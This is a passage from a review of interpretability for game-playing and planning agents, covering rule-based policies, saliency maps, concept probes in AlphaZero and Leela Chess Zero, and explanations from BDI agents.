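A third approach uses the rules themselves as the agent's policy. These rules are hard to find because the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of objects and relations in the game. In *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023) use a trained network to narrow the search. Their system, NUDGE, starts with a very general rule for each action and adds conditions one at a time. It scores each candidate by how closely the rule's action probabilities match the network's over many recorded states, and keeps the best few. Reinforcement learning then uses rewards to set a weight for each rule, so the agent can depart from the network where the network was wrong.

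In one test game, the agent has to fetch a key and reach a door without touching an enemy. One of NUDGE's rules is to go right if the agent doesn't have the key and the key is to its right. A version of NUDGE used 5 rules to play this game, and 6 and 8 rules to play two other games. Compared with an ordinary deep agent, it earned more reward in one of the three games, gave more stable results in another and learned faster in the third.

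NUDGE's advantage was larger when the researchers changed the games without retraining the agents. With five enemies instead of one, NUDGE scored 3.60 and the deep agent −20.88, barely better than random play (−22.5). In another game, the agent is a fish that eats smaller fish. The researchers changed the game so that colour decided which fish it could eat, and replaced the condition "is bigger" in NUDGE's rules with "same colour". NUDGE scored 3.26 and the deep agent −0.37. This comparison favours NUDGE, since the researchers adapted only its rules to the new game, but they could not have edited the network so simply.

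The rules alone do not fully explain NUDGE's choices, which also depend on the weight given to each rule. In a game about opening chests, NUDGE scored 5.66, while an agent with the same rules but equal weights scored 0.51, no better than random play (0.57).

### The shortcut in Pong

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents called SCoBots, which first list the objects on the screen with properties such as position. Fixed functions then calculate relations between the objects, such as distances. A small network learns to choose actions using only these named properties and relations, and VIPER converts the network into a decision tree.

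When the researchers read the tree for Pong, they found that it chose moves by comparing the heights of the two paddles and made little use of information about the ball. They then examined the game and found that the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a slight delay. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation above 99%, so an agent can do well by lining up with its opponent.

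The researchers then made the opponent's paddle invisible while it went on playing. Both the SCoBots and ordinary deep agents fell to the level of random play. Yet the deep agents had seemed to play Pong sensibly, because importance maps, which highlight the parts of the image that most affect a network's output, had marked the ball and both paddles.

The tree was direct evidence only about the SCoBot, but it gave the researchers the idea that the deep agents might depend on the opponent too. The experiment with the invisible paddle established that they did. It does not prove that the deep agents ignored the ball, since an agent that needed both the ball and the opponent would also have failed. To fix the SCoBots, the researchers only had to remove the opponent from the list of objects and train new agents, which could then play both versions of the game.

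This case is also relevant to VIPER's Pong tree, which won every point, as did the network it copied. The tree's inputs did not include the opponent's paddle, so if the network relied on the opponent, the tree could not have shown this.

Pong is unlikely to be an isolated case. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested deep agents of several designs on simplified versions of the Atari games the agents had trained on. The agents' scores dropped sharply, while people coped well, which suggests that the agents had often learned shortcuts.

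### Leaving quick reactions to the network

Rules are good at describing a route to a ladder and bad at describing how to dodge a coconut. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, therefore use both rules and a network. A language model, GPT-4o, writes the rules, and training sets their weights. The final probability of each action is

β × (the network's probability) + (1 − β) × (the rules' probability).

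Readable rules can also set the weight β, which depends on the situation. In the game Kangaroo, β rises when a monkey or a coconut is close and falls when nothing is nearby. Suppose β is 0.8, the network gives "punch" 0.9 and "up" 0.1, and the rules give "up" 1.0. The agent then punches with probability 0.72 and goes up with probability 0.28.

Shindo and colleagues compared BlendRL with the other readable agents and with deep agents trained by two standard methods, DQN and PPO. On this scale, random play scores 0 and a human player 100:

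| Game | DQN | PPO | NUDGE | SCoBots | BlendRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 98.4 | 26.1 | 112.1 | 149.7 | 474.4 |
| Seaquest | 61.3 | 14.8 | −3.6 | 52.2 | 94.7 |
| Donkey Kong | 3.5 | 28.4 | 1.7 | 5.8 | 48.4 |

BlendRL also kept scoring when the researchers removed the enemies or barrels, whereas the PPO agent scored zero in all three games. But the agent is least readable when it is in danger, because that is when the network takes over. A user can learn that the network was in control because a monkey was close, but not why the agent punched instead of retreating. BlendRL offers importance maps for those moments, but this kind of evidence was falsely reassuring in Pong.

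### How large can a readable policy be?

There is no agreed size at which a tree stops being readable. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) notes that the field lacks even a clear definition of readability. It uses measurable stand-ins for how easily a person could work through a policy by hand. VIPER's trees give a sense of the scale. A tree with n nodes has (n + 1)/2 endings, each with its own combination of conditions:

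| Task | Nodes | Endings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole while moving right | 3 | 2 | Perfect score |
| Pong | 31 | 16 | Breaks even |
| Pong | 127 | 64 | 20 points ahead |
| Pong | 769 | 385 | 21 points ahead, the maximum |
| Controlling a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,879 | 4,014, against the network's 4,189 |

At a minute per ending, someone would need about a quarter of an hour to read the 31-node tree, over six hours for the 769-node tree and 81 hours for the largest. So a tree probably stops being readable as a whole somewhere between a few dozen and a few hundred endings. A single decision can still be followed in much larger trees. If the tree is balanced, reaching one of 385 endings takes about 9 questions, and reaching one of 4,879 takes about 12. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a program could check, and 769 nodes is small for that purpose.

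The Overcooked graphs had between 202 and 8,566 nodes. A query on one graph for when the agent uses the "interact" action returned 159 states. Lists of rules are shorter, but several weighted rules can apply at once, so a person may have to combine them to predict the action, which is still manageable with sets of five to eight rules.

The choice of conditions also affects size. When the SCoBots researchers removed ready-made relations such as distance, the trees did worse in six of nine games, while networks using the same objects did clearly worse in only one. A network can recalculate a distance from two positions, but a tree that compares one number at a time has to approximate it with many comparisons.

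### Does readability cost performance?

VIPER's Pong trees need six times as many nodes to gain the last point of the score. The largest tree scored 4% less than its network and was far too big to read. NUDGE did worse than random play in Seaquest, where the agent has to react quickly to many enemies.

There is also evidence that using readable rules does not always lower performance. Three nodes were enough to balance a pole. SCoBots matched or beat deep agents in most of nine Atari games, though in Boxing the version with human guidance scored 69 to the deep agent's 90. The 2025 study of small programs found that making a policy more readable does not necessarily lower its performance and sometimes raises it, and that no type of readable policy offered the best trade-off across all tasks.

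However, many of these comparisons give the readable agent extra help. In Skiing, SCoBots scored −6,530 and the deep agent −23,004. Without the researchers' extra rewards and hand-picked concepts, SCoBots also scored −23,004, so the gain came from human guidance. SCoBots also read the positions of objects from the game's memory, while the deep agents had to work from images. NUDGE's comparison is fairer in this respect, because all the agents received the same descriptions of objects. The evidence supports only the conclusion that readable policies can compete when people can name the relevant objects and relations and a few conditions are enough to choose a good action.

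### Readable priors in a search

A search agent could use readable rules to set its priors and still rely on the search to correct some of the rules' mistakes. If a user asked why the search explored a move so little, the program could show the rule that gave the move a low prior. A network could still provide the value estimates, with each estimate split into meaningful parts where possible.

The rules would have to give probabilities, as NUDGE's do, because a tree that outputs only one action gives every other action a prior of 0. In AlphaZero's formula, those actions would get no bonus for being unexplored, and the search would normally never try them. Poor probabilities would be less harmful but would waste simulations, as in the example with actions A and B.

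The hard part of writing rules for chess and Go would be supplying their conditions. Positions and distances are enough for Pong, but a good Go move may depend on patterns across the whole board that players recognise but can't define.

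## Can the reasons be read out of an ordinary trained network?

A network that plays Go well presumably responds to some of the patterns that players recognise but can't define. Researchers have tried to find such patterns inside networks that nobody designed to be readable. If they succeeded, developers could explain an agent they already have without retraining it or weakening its play.

### Highlighting the input

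The importance maps that gave false reassurance in Pong are saliency maps. A saliency map shows how strongly each part of the input affects one number in the network's output. For a value network this number is the value estimate, and for a network that proposes actions it is the score of one action. In a board game, a program can measure the effect by removing one piece at a time, which researchers call occlusion. If removing a pawn lowers the value estimate from 0.70 to 0.40, that pawn gets a saliency of 0.30. In a video game, the program can blur a patch of the screen or paint over an object with the background colour. Gradient methods leave the input unchanged and calculate how quickly the output would respond to a tiny change in each part. A method called LIME makes many random changes to the input and fits a simple linear formula to the results.

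These methods can disagree about the same network. Pálsson and Björnsson (2022), in *Evaluating Interpretability Methods for DNNs in Game-Playing Agents*, compared several of them on Breakthrough, where each player tries to get a piece to the far side of the board. They trained an AlphaZero-style network, removed the piece that a method ranked highest or lowest, and let the network play the game out against itself. Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, gives the results. In positions that the network judged to be even, the player to move won 51% of games with all the pieces in place. Removing a piece changed this as follows:

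| Method | Wins without the top-ranked piece | Wins without the lowest-ranked piece |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 49% | 52% |
| Occlusion | 31% | 46% |
| LIME | 34% | 55% |
| Shapley values, estimated by sampling | 38% | 58% |

The piece that the gradient method ranked highest hardly affected the result, so a user who trusted that map would have focused on the wrong piece. LIME and Shapley sampling also did best at identifying the winning piece four moves before it won the game. Occlusion did worst at this, even though removing its top-ranked piece did the most damage.

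The tests compare each map with what happened in the games, so they don't quite test faithfulness. If the network overrated a useless pawn, a faithful map would highlight that pawn, and the test would count this as an error. That was probably a small problem here because the network's estimates were fairly accurate. In positions where its estimates averaged 0.90 on a scale from −1 to 1, which predicts a 95% win rate, the player to move won 90% of games. The same problem would be serious for KataGo's rings.

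Even a good map shows only which pieces mattered, not why. A highlighted pawn may be about to win or may be holding back an enemy piece. A method that works by removing pieces also has trouble with empty squares, which Pálsson points out are often crucial in chess, where a rook needs an open line.

### Testing what the maps suggest

People usually fill in the missing reason themselves. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims about game-playing agents in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experiment. One claim was that the agent had noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues could not see how to test whether the agent had "misunderstood" something.

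They then tested three typical claims by changing the game instead of the picture. Blurring part of a screen produces an image the game would never show, so the network's response to it may mean little. Moving an object inside the game produces a normal image.

The first claim was that agents playing Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, learn to aim at tunnels. Agents often dig a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it, and the saliency map lights up around the tunnel. If the claim is right, the bright area should follow the tunnel when the whole wall moves sideways. Atrey and colleagues found that the saliency weakened when they moved the wall one way and strengthened when they moved it the other way. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. Much of the brightness depended on where the tunnel was, so the map was poor evidence that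 the agent recognised tunnels in general.

The second claim was about Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the agent's on-screen character, which suggested that the agent used the score to keep its place on a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues replaced the score with a fixed number, random numbers, a falling count or occasional zeros. The agent did worse by different amounts, so the score did affect its play. But the maps looked much the same each time, and changes in saliency were only weakly correlated with changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27), so the maps could not have shown which changes would do the most harm.

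The third claim came from watching the maps, where enemies seemed to light up as they approached, but observers mostly imagined this pattern. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance and its brightness on the map, and moving enemies closer had almost no effect on it.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are a tool for exploring, not for explaining. They tested one type of agent in two games, so other maps may well be more reliable. But a user can't tell whether a particular map is reliable without running the experiment it suggests.

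### Looking for chess concepts in AlphaZero

Many of a chess player's reasons, such as an unsafe king, don't belong to any one piece. A probe can look for such concepts in the network's activations, the numbers that each layer produces as it processes a position. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained probes on AlphaZero's network without its search. Each of the 20 main layers produces 16,384 activations. If **z** is the list of activations from one layer, the probe predicts the concept's value as

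**w** · **z** + b.

Training fits the weights **w** and the constant b to known examples, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe turns this sum into a probability. The probe is kept simple so that it can't compute much about chess by itself.

The concepts included the parts of Stockfish 8's readable evaluation, such as material, mobility, threats and king safety. McGrath and colleagues added 116 of their own, such as whether a player has both bishops. They trained a separate probe for each concept at each layer, at many points during AlphaZero's training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. They scored the probes on 30,000 other positions. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than guessing or always giving the average. For baselines, they used probes on the raw board and on an untrained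 network.

AlphaZero had never seen a human game, yet probes found many human chess concepts in its network. For many of these concepts, the probes' scores stayed low until about 32,000 of the million training steps and then rose quickly. In the trained network, the scores typically rose through the first ten layers and then levelled off. A probe could account for over 75% of the variation in Stockfish's total score for a position.

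McGrath and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicted AlphaZero's value estimate from six of Stockfish's concepts. Material and space began to contribute to the prediction after about 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility began to contribute after 8,000, but their weights did not grow substantially until 32,000. Before seeing these results, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik studied games between different versions of the program. He also thought that it had learned about material first and king safety later.

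Some concepts never became predictable. The longer 2021 version of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that even the best probe for the number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop did poorly, and that a few concepts scored close to zero throughout. Disproportionately many of these involved pawns. The probe may be the cause, since there are usually more pawns than other pieces, and a probe with few non-zero weights can't cover them all. Other concepts, including threats, were easy to predict from the early layers and much harder from the later ones. The network may have used them for intermediate steps and then discarded them, or stored them in a form that a linear probe can't read.

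### A concept can be present without being used

The mail robot shows why a successful probe is weak evidence of a reason. The robot's network responded to blue carpets, which in training were always in the empty corridors. If a developer trains a probe for "this corridor is empty" on the network's activations, the probe can succeed every time by detecting the network's response to the carpet. New test images from the same building would not expose the mistake, because the same correlation holds there. The developer would conclude that the robot knows which corridors are empty, and would probably assume that it chooses them for that reason.

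McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes establish only a correlation and can't rule out that the network contains something else that usually accompanies the concept. Changing one concept to see what happens is difficult in chess because it can change others too. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check.

Pálsson measured how closely the accuracy of probes for a concept matches the concept's importance to playing strength, using the neural network in a later version of Stockfish. For each concept, such as having an extra queen or a pair of bishops, he trained one network normally and another on data without positions containing that concept. He then had the two play each other and took the second network's loss of playing strength as the concept's importance. The correlation between importance and the accuracy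 of probes on the normal network was 0.68 to 0.73, depending on the type of probe. With only six concepts in the published plots, even a correlation of 0.73 could easily be due to chance.

Pálsson got better results by taking a probe's accuracy on the normal network and subtracting its accuracy on the network trained without the concept. This difference correlated with the concept's importance at 0.83 to 0.92. The subtraction removes the part of the probe's success that doesn't depend on the network having learned the concept. But a developer has to train another network for every concept, which takes away much of the appeal of reading reasons out of a network that already exists. The test also measures a concept's importance for overall playing strength, and a concept that matters in most games may have nothing to do with the move a user is asking about.

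A failed probe can also mislead. Pálsson trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a chess position and then reconstructs it. As training went on, the compressed layer passed more information about the white queen to the reconstruction. A probe that was a small neural network detected this increase, but the linear probe did not. So McGrath and colleagues' low scores for pawn concepts don't prove that AlphaZero ignores those concepts.

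### Concepts that nobody had named

Probes can find only the concepts that someone thought to look for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that chess players might not have. Their method uses the search tree to find out what the network's activity has to do with a choice:

1. Pick a position where AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version of it prefer different moves, since these are likely to involve something learned late in training.
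2. Run the search, and take the line of play it prefers and some inferior lines from the same tree.
3. Record the network's activations at each position along these lines.
4. Find a list of weights **v**, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that **v** · **z** is higher along the preferred line than along the inferior ones at every step.

The weights **v** are the candidate concept. For a plan that prevents something, the comparison is reversed. Schut and colleagues ignore pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, because the choice between them may have been arbitrary.

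This produces many candidates, most of them useless or already familiar. The researchers filtered them first by testing whether each concept could be taught. They took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in less than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then compared how well each remaining **v** could be built from patterns of activity in AlphaZero's games and in human games, and removed the 27.1% that did not fit AlphaZero's games consistently better. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates remained.

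Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. Each first tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
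|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it to a square where Black would chase it away with a pawn, then moved it to the central one. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which made a queen sacrifice work several moves later.

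Four people are too few to show how well such teaching works, and there was no comparison group. The grandmasters may have improved because an hour of studying AlphaZero's moves would prompt anyone to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think that players of this level are less susceptible to it. They did include a comparison when teaching the networks, which learned less from random positions than from examples of the concept. The reported standard error of 0.12, on an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, also looks too small. The grandmasters improved on eight concepts, got worse on two and stayed the same on three, and whole-number changes in that pattern imply a standard error of at least 0.3.

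These concepts have no names, and Schut and colleagues warn that their own descriptions may not capture them fully. An agent could explain a move by showing the user other positions where the same **v** distinguishes the good plan from the bad ones. A grandmaster can learn from such examples, but most users would probably need words. The experiments tested whether the concepts were teachable and new, which doesn't show whether AlphaZero would choose another move if someone removed **v** from its activity.

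### Looking ahead without a search

McGrath and colleagues' probes could predict whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network seemed to be looking at least one move ahead. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested this idea in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) by intervening inside the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open program built like AlphaZero. They switched off the program's search and used only the network that proposes moves, which processes each position once.

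In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The network only has to propose the knight move. If it finds that move by recognising a familiar pattern, h4 should be no more important than other squares. If it looks ahead, its activations should contain information about the rook move. Leela's network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could look for that information in the activations for h4.

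They used a technique called activation patching. They changed the position slightly so that the solution no longer worked, and recorded the network's activations on this altered position. Then they ran the network on the original position, but replaced the activations for one square at one layer with those from the altered position. If the network's confidence in the right move drops, the original activations for that square held information that the network needed.

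They did this for 22,500 puzzles. At the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to lowering its probability from 50% to 13%. When they patched the squares that had no obvious connection to the solution, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%.

The researchers then found that one component of the network often passes information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting this connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar ones, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A reduction of 1.5 is equivalent to a drop from 50% to 18%. Removing the component's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect. A probe could also predict the third move with 92% accuracy, and in this case the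 interventions provide the evidence that the network uses the information the probe finds.

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, and the effects were smaller when the opponent's reply did not land on the same square as the first move. Their results therefore show that the network sometimes looks ahead, but not how often it does so in ordinary games. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, but that this behavior varies greatly with the position.

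Even when a network looks ahead, the result may not decide its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments using what it calls forgotten puzzles, to test whether look-ahead had failed or been overridden. It concludes that the network's learned preferences can override its look-ahead. An explanation that reported the line of play found inside the network would then describe a real computation but give the wrong reason for the move.

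### A plan inside a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays the game using only a neural network, with no separate search procedure or model of what its actions will do. The network processes the position three times before each move, and earlier research had found that the agent plays better with extra time to compute.

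Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probe for a square used only the 32 activations that the network keeps for that square in one layer. These probes did far better than probes given the maze itself. When the researchers drew the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

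The arrows also changed as the network computed. The agent extended paths forward from boxes and backward from targets at the same time, and sometimes dropped a blocked route and built a longer one. Bush and colleagues could make the agent form and carry out a different plan by changing the activations that encoded the arrows. This makes the arrows a much better candidate for the agent's reasons than a concept that a probe can only detect. Guessing correctly which concepts to look for helped the researchers, and this is easier in a maze of 64 squares than in Go.

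### Planning that the search tree leaves out

If a guiding network can look ahead, the visible search tree may contain only part of the agent's planning. Suppose Leela's full program plays the knight to g6 after a very short search. The tree might show a high prior and a few visits for the knight move, but not the rook move that justifies it. The network may already have taken the rook move into account when it set the prior. An explanation drawn from the tree would then suggest that the program chose the knight move without looking ahead to the rook move.

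The same applies to value estimates, since an estimate at the end of a ten-move branch may reflect a capture on move eleven. McGrath and colleagues found hints of this in the positions where a probe's prediction of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 of these positions where the probe was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. The network's evaluation seemed to include the capture already, while Stockfish left it to its search.

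Developers could look for the missing part in two stages. They would first replace the prior and search again to see whether the decision depended on it, then patch the network to see which future squares the prior depended on. The second stage is hard for the moves that users most want explained. Jenner and colleagues left out the puzzles that Leela got wrong because they would not have known which squares to look at without knowing which line the network had considered. They also studied the network without its search, so their results explain the moves it proposes and not necessarily the moves the full program plays.

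### From activations to logic

To use these findings in everyday explanations, an agent needs them in a form it can reason with. *Towards Explaining Actions of Learning Agents* (Rodrigues, Knorr and colleagues, 2023) builds on a method that connects a trained network to a logical description of its domain. Experts write down the relevant concepts and how they relate. Small mapping networks, which do the same job as probes, then translate the main network's activations into statements using those concepts. A reasoning program can combine these statements with the experts' rules to explain an output. The method leaves the main network unchanged and works regardless of how it was trained. Designing a good mapping network for every concept takes a lot of work, so Rodrigues and colleagues automate the search for suitable designs.

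For the mail robot, one mapping network might indicate that the north corridor is empty and another that the south corridor is crowded. The experts might supply the rules that crowds cause delays and that the robot should avoid delays. The robot could then explain in complete sentences, with every step logically valid, that it went north to avoid a delay.

The explanation would still be wrong about the cause, because the network chose north because the carpet there was blue. The logic guarantees that the conclusion follows from the statements, but not that the network used them. SCoBots avoid this problem because they compute their actions only from named properties, whereas here the network acts first and the program finds the concepts afterwards. Before the robot gives "the corridor was empty" as its reason, a developer should change the activations that encode emptiness and check that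 the route changes. Including "the carpet is blue" among the concepts would also help, but somebody would have to think of it first.

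## How do agents built on goals and plans explain a choice that a network made?

A BDI agent can cite its beliefs and goals as the causes of a choice, without anyone searching a network's activations for them. This explanation works only when the agent's written procedure makes the decision, and many developers now use a network for part of it. Of the 98 papers on machine learning in BDI-style agents that Agiollo and Omicini surveyed, 62 apply it to planning, which includes choosing between stored plans.

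### Six reasons for fetching a staff card

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) presents an algorithm for answering "Why did you do X?" from a goal-plan tree, which shows how the agent's goals break down into smaller goals and actions. At some nodes the agent has to do everything below it, and at others it picks one option.

In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee and has three plans:

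- Kitchen coffee is free but poor. The agent needs a staff card, either its own or a colleague's.
- Office coffee is free and decent, but it comes from the office of a colleague called Ann, who has to be there.
- Shop coffee is good but expensive, so the agent needs money.

One day both cards are available, the agent has money, and Ann is out. The agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. To explain why it fetched the card, the algorithm collects three kinds of factors. Desires are the goals above the action in the tree. The algorithm leaves out goals that only call for a choice, because "I wanted kitchen coffee" is more informative than "I wanted coffee". Beliefs are the conditions that made the action possible and the failed conditions that ruled out other plans. Valuings are preferences between options. If an option was available and the agent didn't take it, the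 algorithm infers that the agent preferred the one it took.

| Factor | Kind | Still included if the user asks "instead of a colleague's card?" |
|---|---|---|
| I wanted kitchen coffee | Desire | No |
| I had my own card | Belief | Yes |
| A staff card was available | Belief | No |
| Ann was not in her office | Belief | No |
| I preferred my own card to a colleague's | Valuing | Yes |
| I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Valuing | No |

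The contrastive question works as a filter that cuts the six factors to two, because the other four apply to both cards.

How much the filter removes depends on the foil. If the user asked why the agent fetched its card instead of walking to the shop, the same rules would keep all six factors, because the two actions share only the top goal of getting coffee. If the user names no foil, the algorithm keeps every factor that is relevant to at least one possible foil. The filter removes more in bigger trees. Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees and found that once the full explanation had more than about 10 factors, the median contrastive explanation stopped growing. This test measured only length, and a separate study with people had mixed results.

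### A network picks the coffee

Winikoff's agent contains no network, and the paper doesn't examine what would happen if one were added. Suppose a network chooses whenever more than one coffee plan is available. It learned from past trips, when the shop usually had a long queue at half past eight, so at that time it scores the kitchen at 0.7 and the shop at 0.3. Today is a public holiday and the shop is empty, but the agent still goes to the kitchen.

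The algorithm returns the same six factors as before. The desires and beliefs are still accurate and explain which plans were possible. But "I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee" now only restates the network's output, and the user learns nothing about the time of day. The algorithm infers the preference from the choice, so it would give the same answer if the agent had tossed a coin.

The tree limits where the network can matter. Each of the three plans is either available or not, which makes eight combinations. In one the agent gets no coffee, and in three it has only one option. The network can affect the choice only in the other four. If Ann is out and the agent has no money, for example, the kitchen is the only option, so a complete explanation of why the agent chose it doesn't need to mention the network.

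Winikoff's trees can also put options in a fixed order, so that the agent takes the first one available. If the order were office, then kitchen, then shop, "Ann was out" would fully explain why the agent went to the kitchen. Developers give up this simple kind of explanation when they let a network rank the plans each time.

Winikoff notes that designers can record each plan's effects on things the agent values, which would explain its preferences more precisely. The agent could then answer that it preferred the kitchen because the coffee there is free. If the agent compares prices when it chooses, that answer gives a cause of the choice. But the network in this example never received the prices, so the answer would be a justification presented as a cause. That is worse than the uninformative "I preferred it", because the user would think they had learned the reason.

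A developer could find the real reason for the choice by running the network again with one input changed. If the network picks the shop at ten o'clock, with everything else the same, the agent can add that the time of day determined the choice. This is much easier than rerunning a tree search, as long as the network's inputs have names. If the input is a camera image, the developer faces the same difficulties as with saliency maps and probes.

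The agent could also say that it acted on the network's advice. Agiollo and Omicini describe a system by Montagna and co-workers in which a trained decision tree suggests an action and the suggestion becomes one of the agent's beliefs. The agent then decides whether to follow it or to rely on knowledge from experts. If the agent says "I went to the kitchen because the trained model recommended it", the user learns where the choice came from but not why the model recommended it.

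Networks can also narrow the options before planning starts. The robot planner in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Long-Horizon Task Planning Under Complex Logical Constraints* (2026) uses a network to score how important each object is to the task. It removes the low-scoring objects, which leaves a symbolic planner with much less to search. But if such a network gave the agent's wallet a low score, the planner would find no way to buy coffee. If someone then asked "Why not the shop?", the agent might answer that no plan existed, which would be true only of the problem without the wallet.

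### Ann was behind her monitor

Suppose that written rules choose the plan and a network only supplies beliefs. From a camera image of Ann's office, the network calculates a 93% probability that the room is empty, so the agent stores the belief that Ann is not there. But she is sitting behind a large monitor. If a user asks why the agent didn't get office coffee, it will answer that Ann was not in her office. The answer is false, but it is faithful because this belief did rule out the plan.

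A user can check a belief that the agent states, as with the mail robot that wrongly believed a corridor was locked, but can't check "I preferred kitchen coffee". This only helps if the explanation includes the belief. The two-factor answer about the staff cards doesn't mention Ann, so a user who asked only that question would not discover the mistake that may have sent the agent to the kitchen.

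The agent might also catch the mistake in its belief revision step, for example by comparing the belief with Ann's calendar. Agiollo and Omicini found only seven papers that used machine learning in this step, and most of them turned sensor data into beliefs without resolving conflicts. Agiollo and Omicini suggest that agents could represent beliefs as probabilities. An agent could then answer, "I was 93% sure that Ann was out." That would be more honest, although 93% may be too high if the network is overconfident.

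### Sending everything through one executive

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) keeps networks out of high-level decisions and restricts them to narrow functions such as recognising objects in images. A "Central Executive", made up of a BDI agent and an explanation program, receives all the robot's information and makes those decisions. Other components may exchange information directly only if the executive receives it at the same time.

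Their example is a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store and measures radiation near steel drums. An operator might ask why it went to waypoint C instead of waypoint B. The rover can answer that its sensors detected an obstacle on the way to B and that it must not collide with obstacles. Because the executive also stores the sensor data, the rover can show the operator an image of the supposed obstacle. With the same feature, a person looking at the picture might have spotted Ann behind the monitor.

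The rover could also explain why it would reject an instruction. If a safety inspector asks why it can't go to waypoint X, the executive tries out the instruction internally and reports the rule that blocks it, such as a minimum distance from the drums. This requires changes to the agent's normal reasoning cycle, but it lets inspectors test the rules before the rover enters the building.

Developers can also use a program checker to prove properties of every decision the BDI agent could make. One suggested property is that the rover will eventually believe it has reached its goal. A rover with a faulty position estimate could satisfy this property in the wrong corridor, because the proof covers the agent's reasoning but not its perception. The explanations have the same limit, so the rover can't explain why a pattern of pixels counted as an obstacle. Luckcuck and colleagues had not built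 the system, so there are no results to show how well it works.

### Planners that direct learned skills

In another design, a symbolic planner chooses the steps and networks carry them out. *SDRL* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this on the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to fetch a key and open a door. This takes more than 200 individual moves, and standard deep agents often score 0. The researchers described the room with six locations and a few rules, and wrote code to recognise objects on the screen. The planner could then order 13 subtasks, such as going from the lower left ladder to the key. The networks learned ten of them, and the final plan used seven.

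The agent reached the maximum score of 400 after about 1.5 million training samples. A comparison agent that also learned subtasks, but without a symbolic planner, could not do so reliably after 2.5 million. Lyu and colleagues argue that people can follow their agent's learning from charts of the subtasks, but they did not measure how understandable the agent was.

This agent can explain why it fetched the key first, because the rules state what a player needs to open the door. It can also explain some of its preferences. The program tracks how often each network completes its subtask, and heavily penalises the subtask if the success rate over the last 100 episodes is below 90%. One network learned to reach a spot beside a rotating skull and then lost the ability, so the planner dropped that subtask. The agent could truthfully say, "I avoid that route because I usually fail at it." But it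 cannot explain why it jumped at a particular moment, because a network made that decision from pixels.

The same division can help people find the cause of a failure. *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (2025) describes robots that learn skills from as few as five demonstrations and combine them with a planner. The robots failed only when a skill didn't have its expected effect, never because of faulty reasoning. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, where the player moves a stack of discs one at a time, the comparison methods failed even with 500 demonstrations.

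Readable steps don't guarantee a readable choice of steps, though. The robot controller in *NS-VLA* (2026) turns an instruction into a list of simple actions and splits each decision into two probabilities:

P(step and movement) = P(step | history) × P(movement | step, history).

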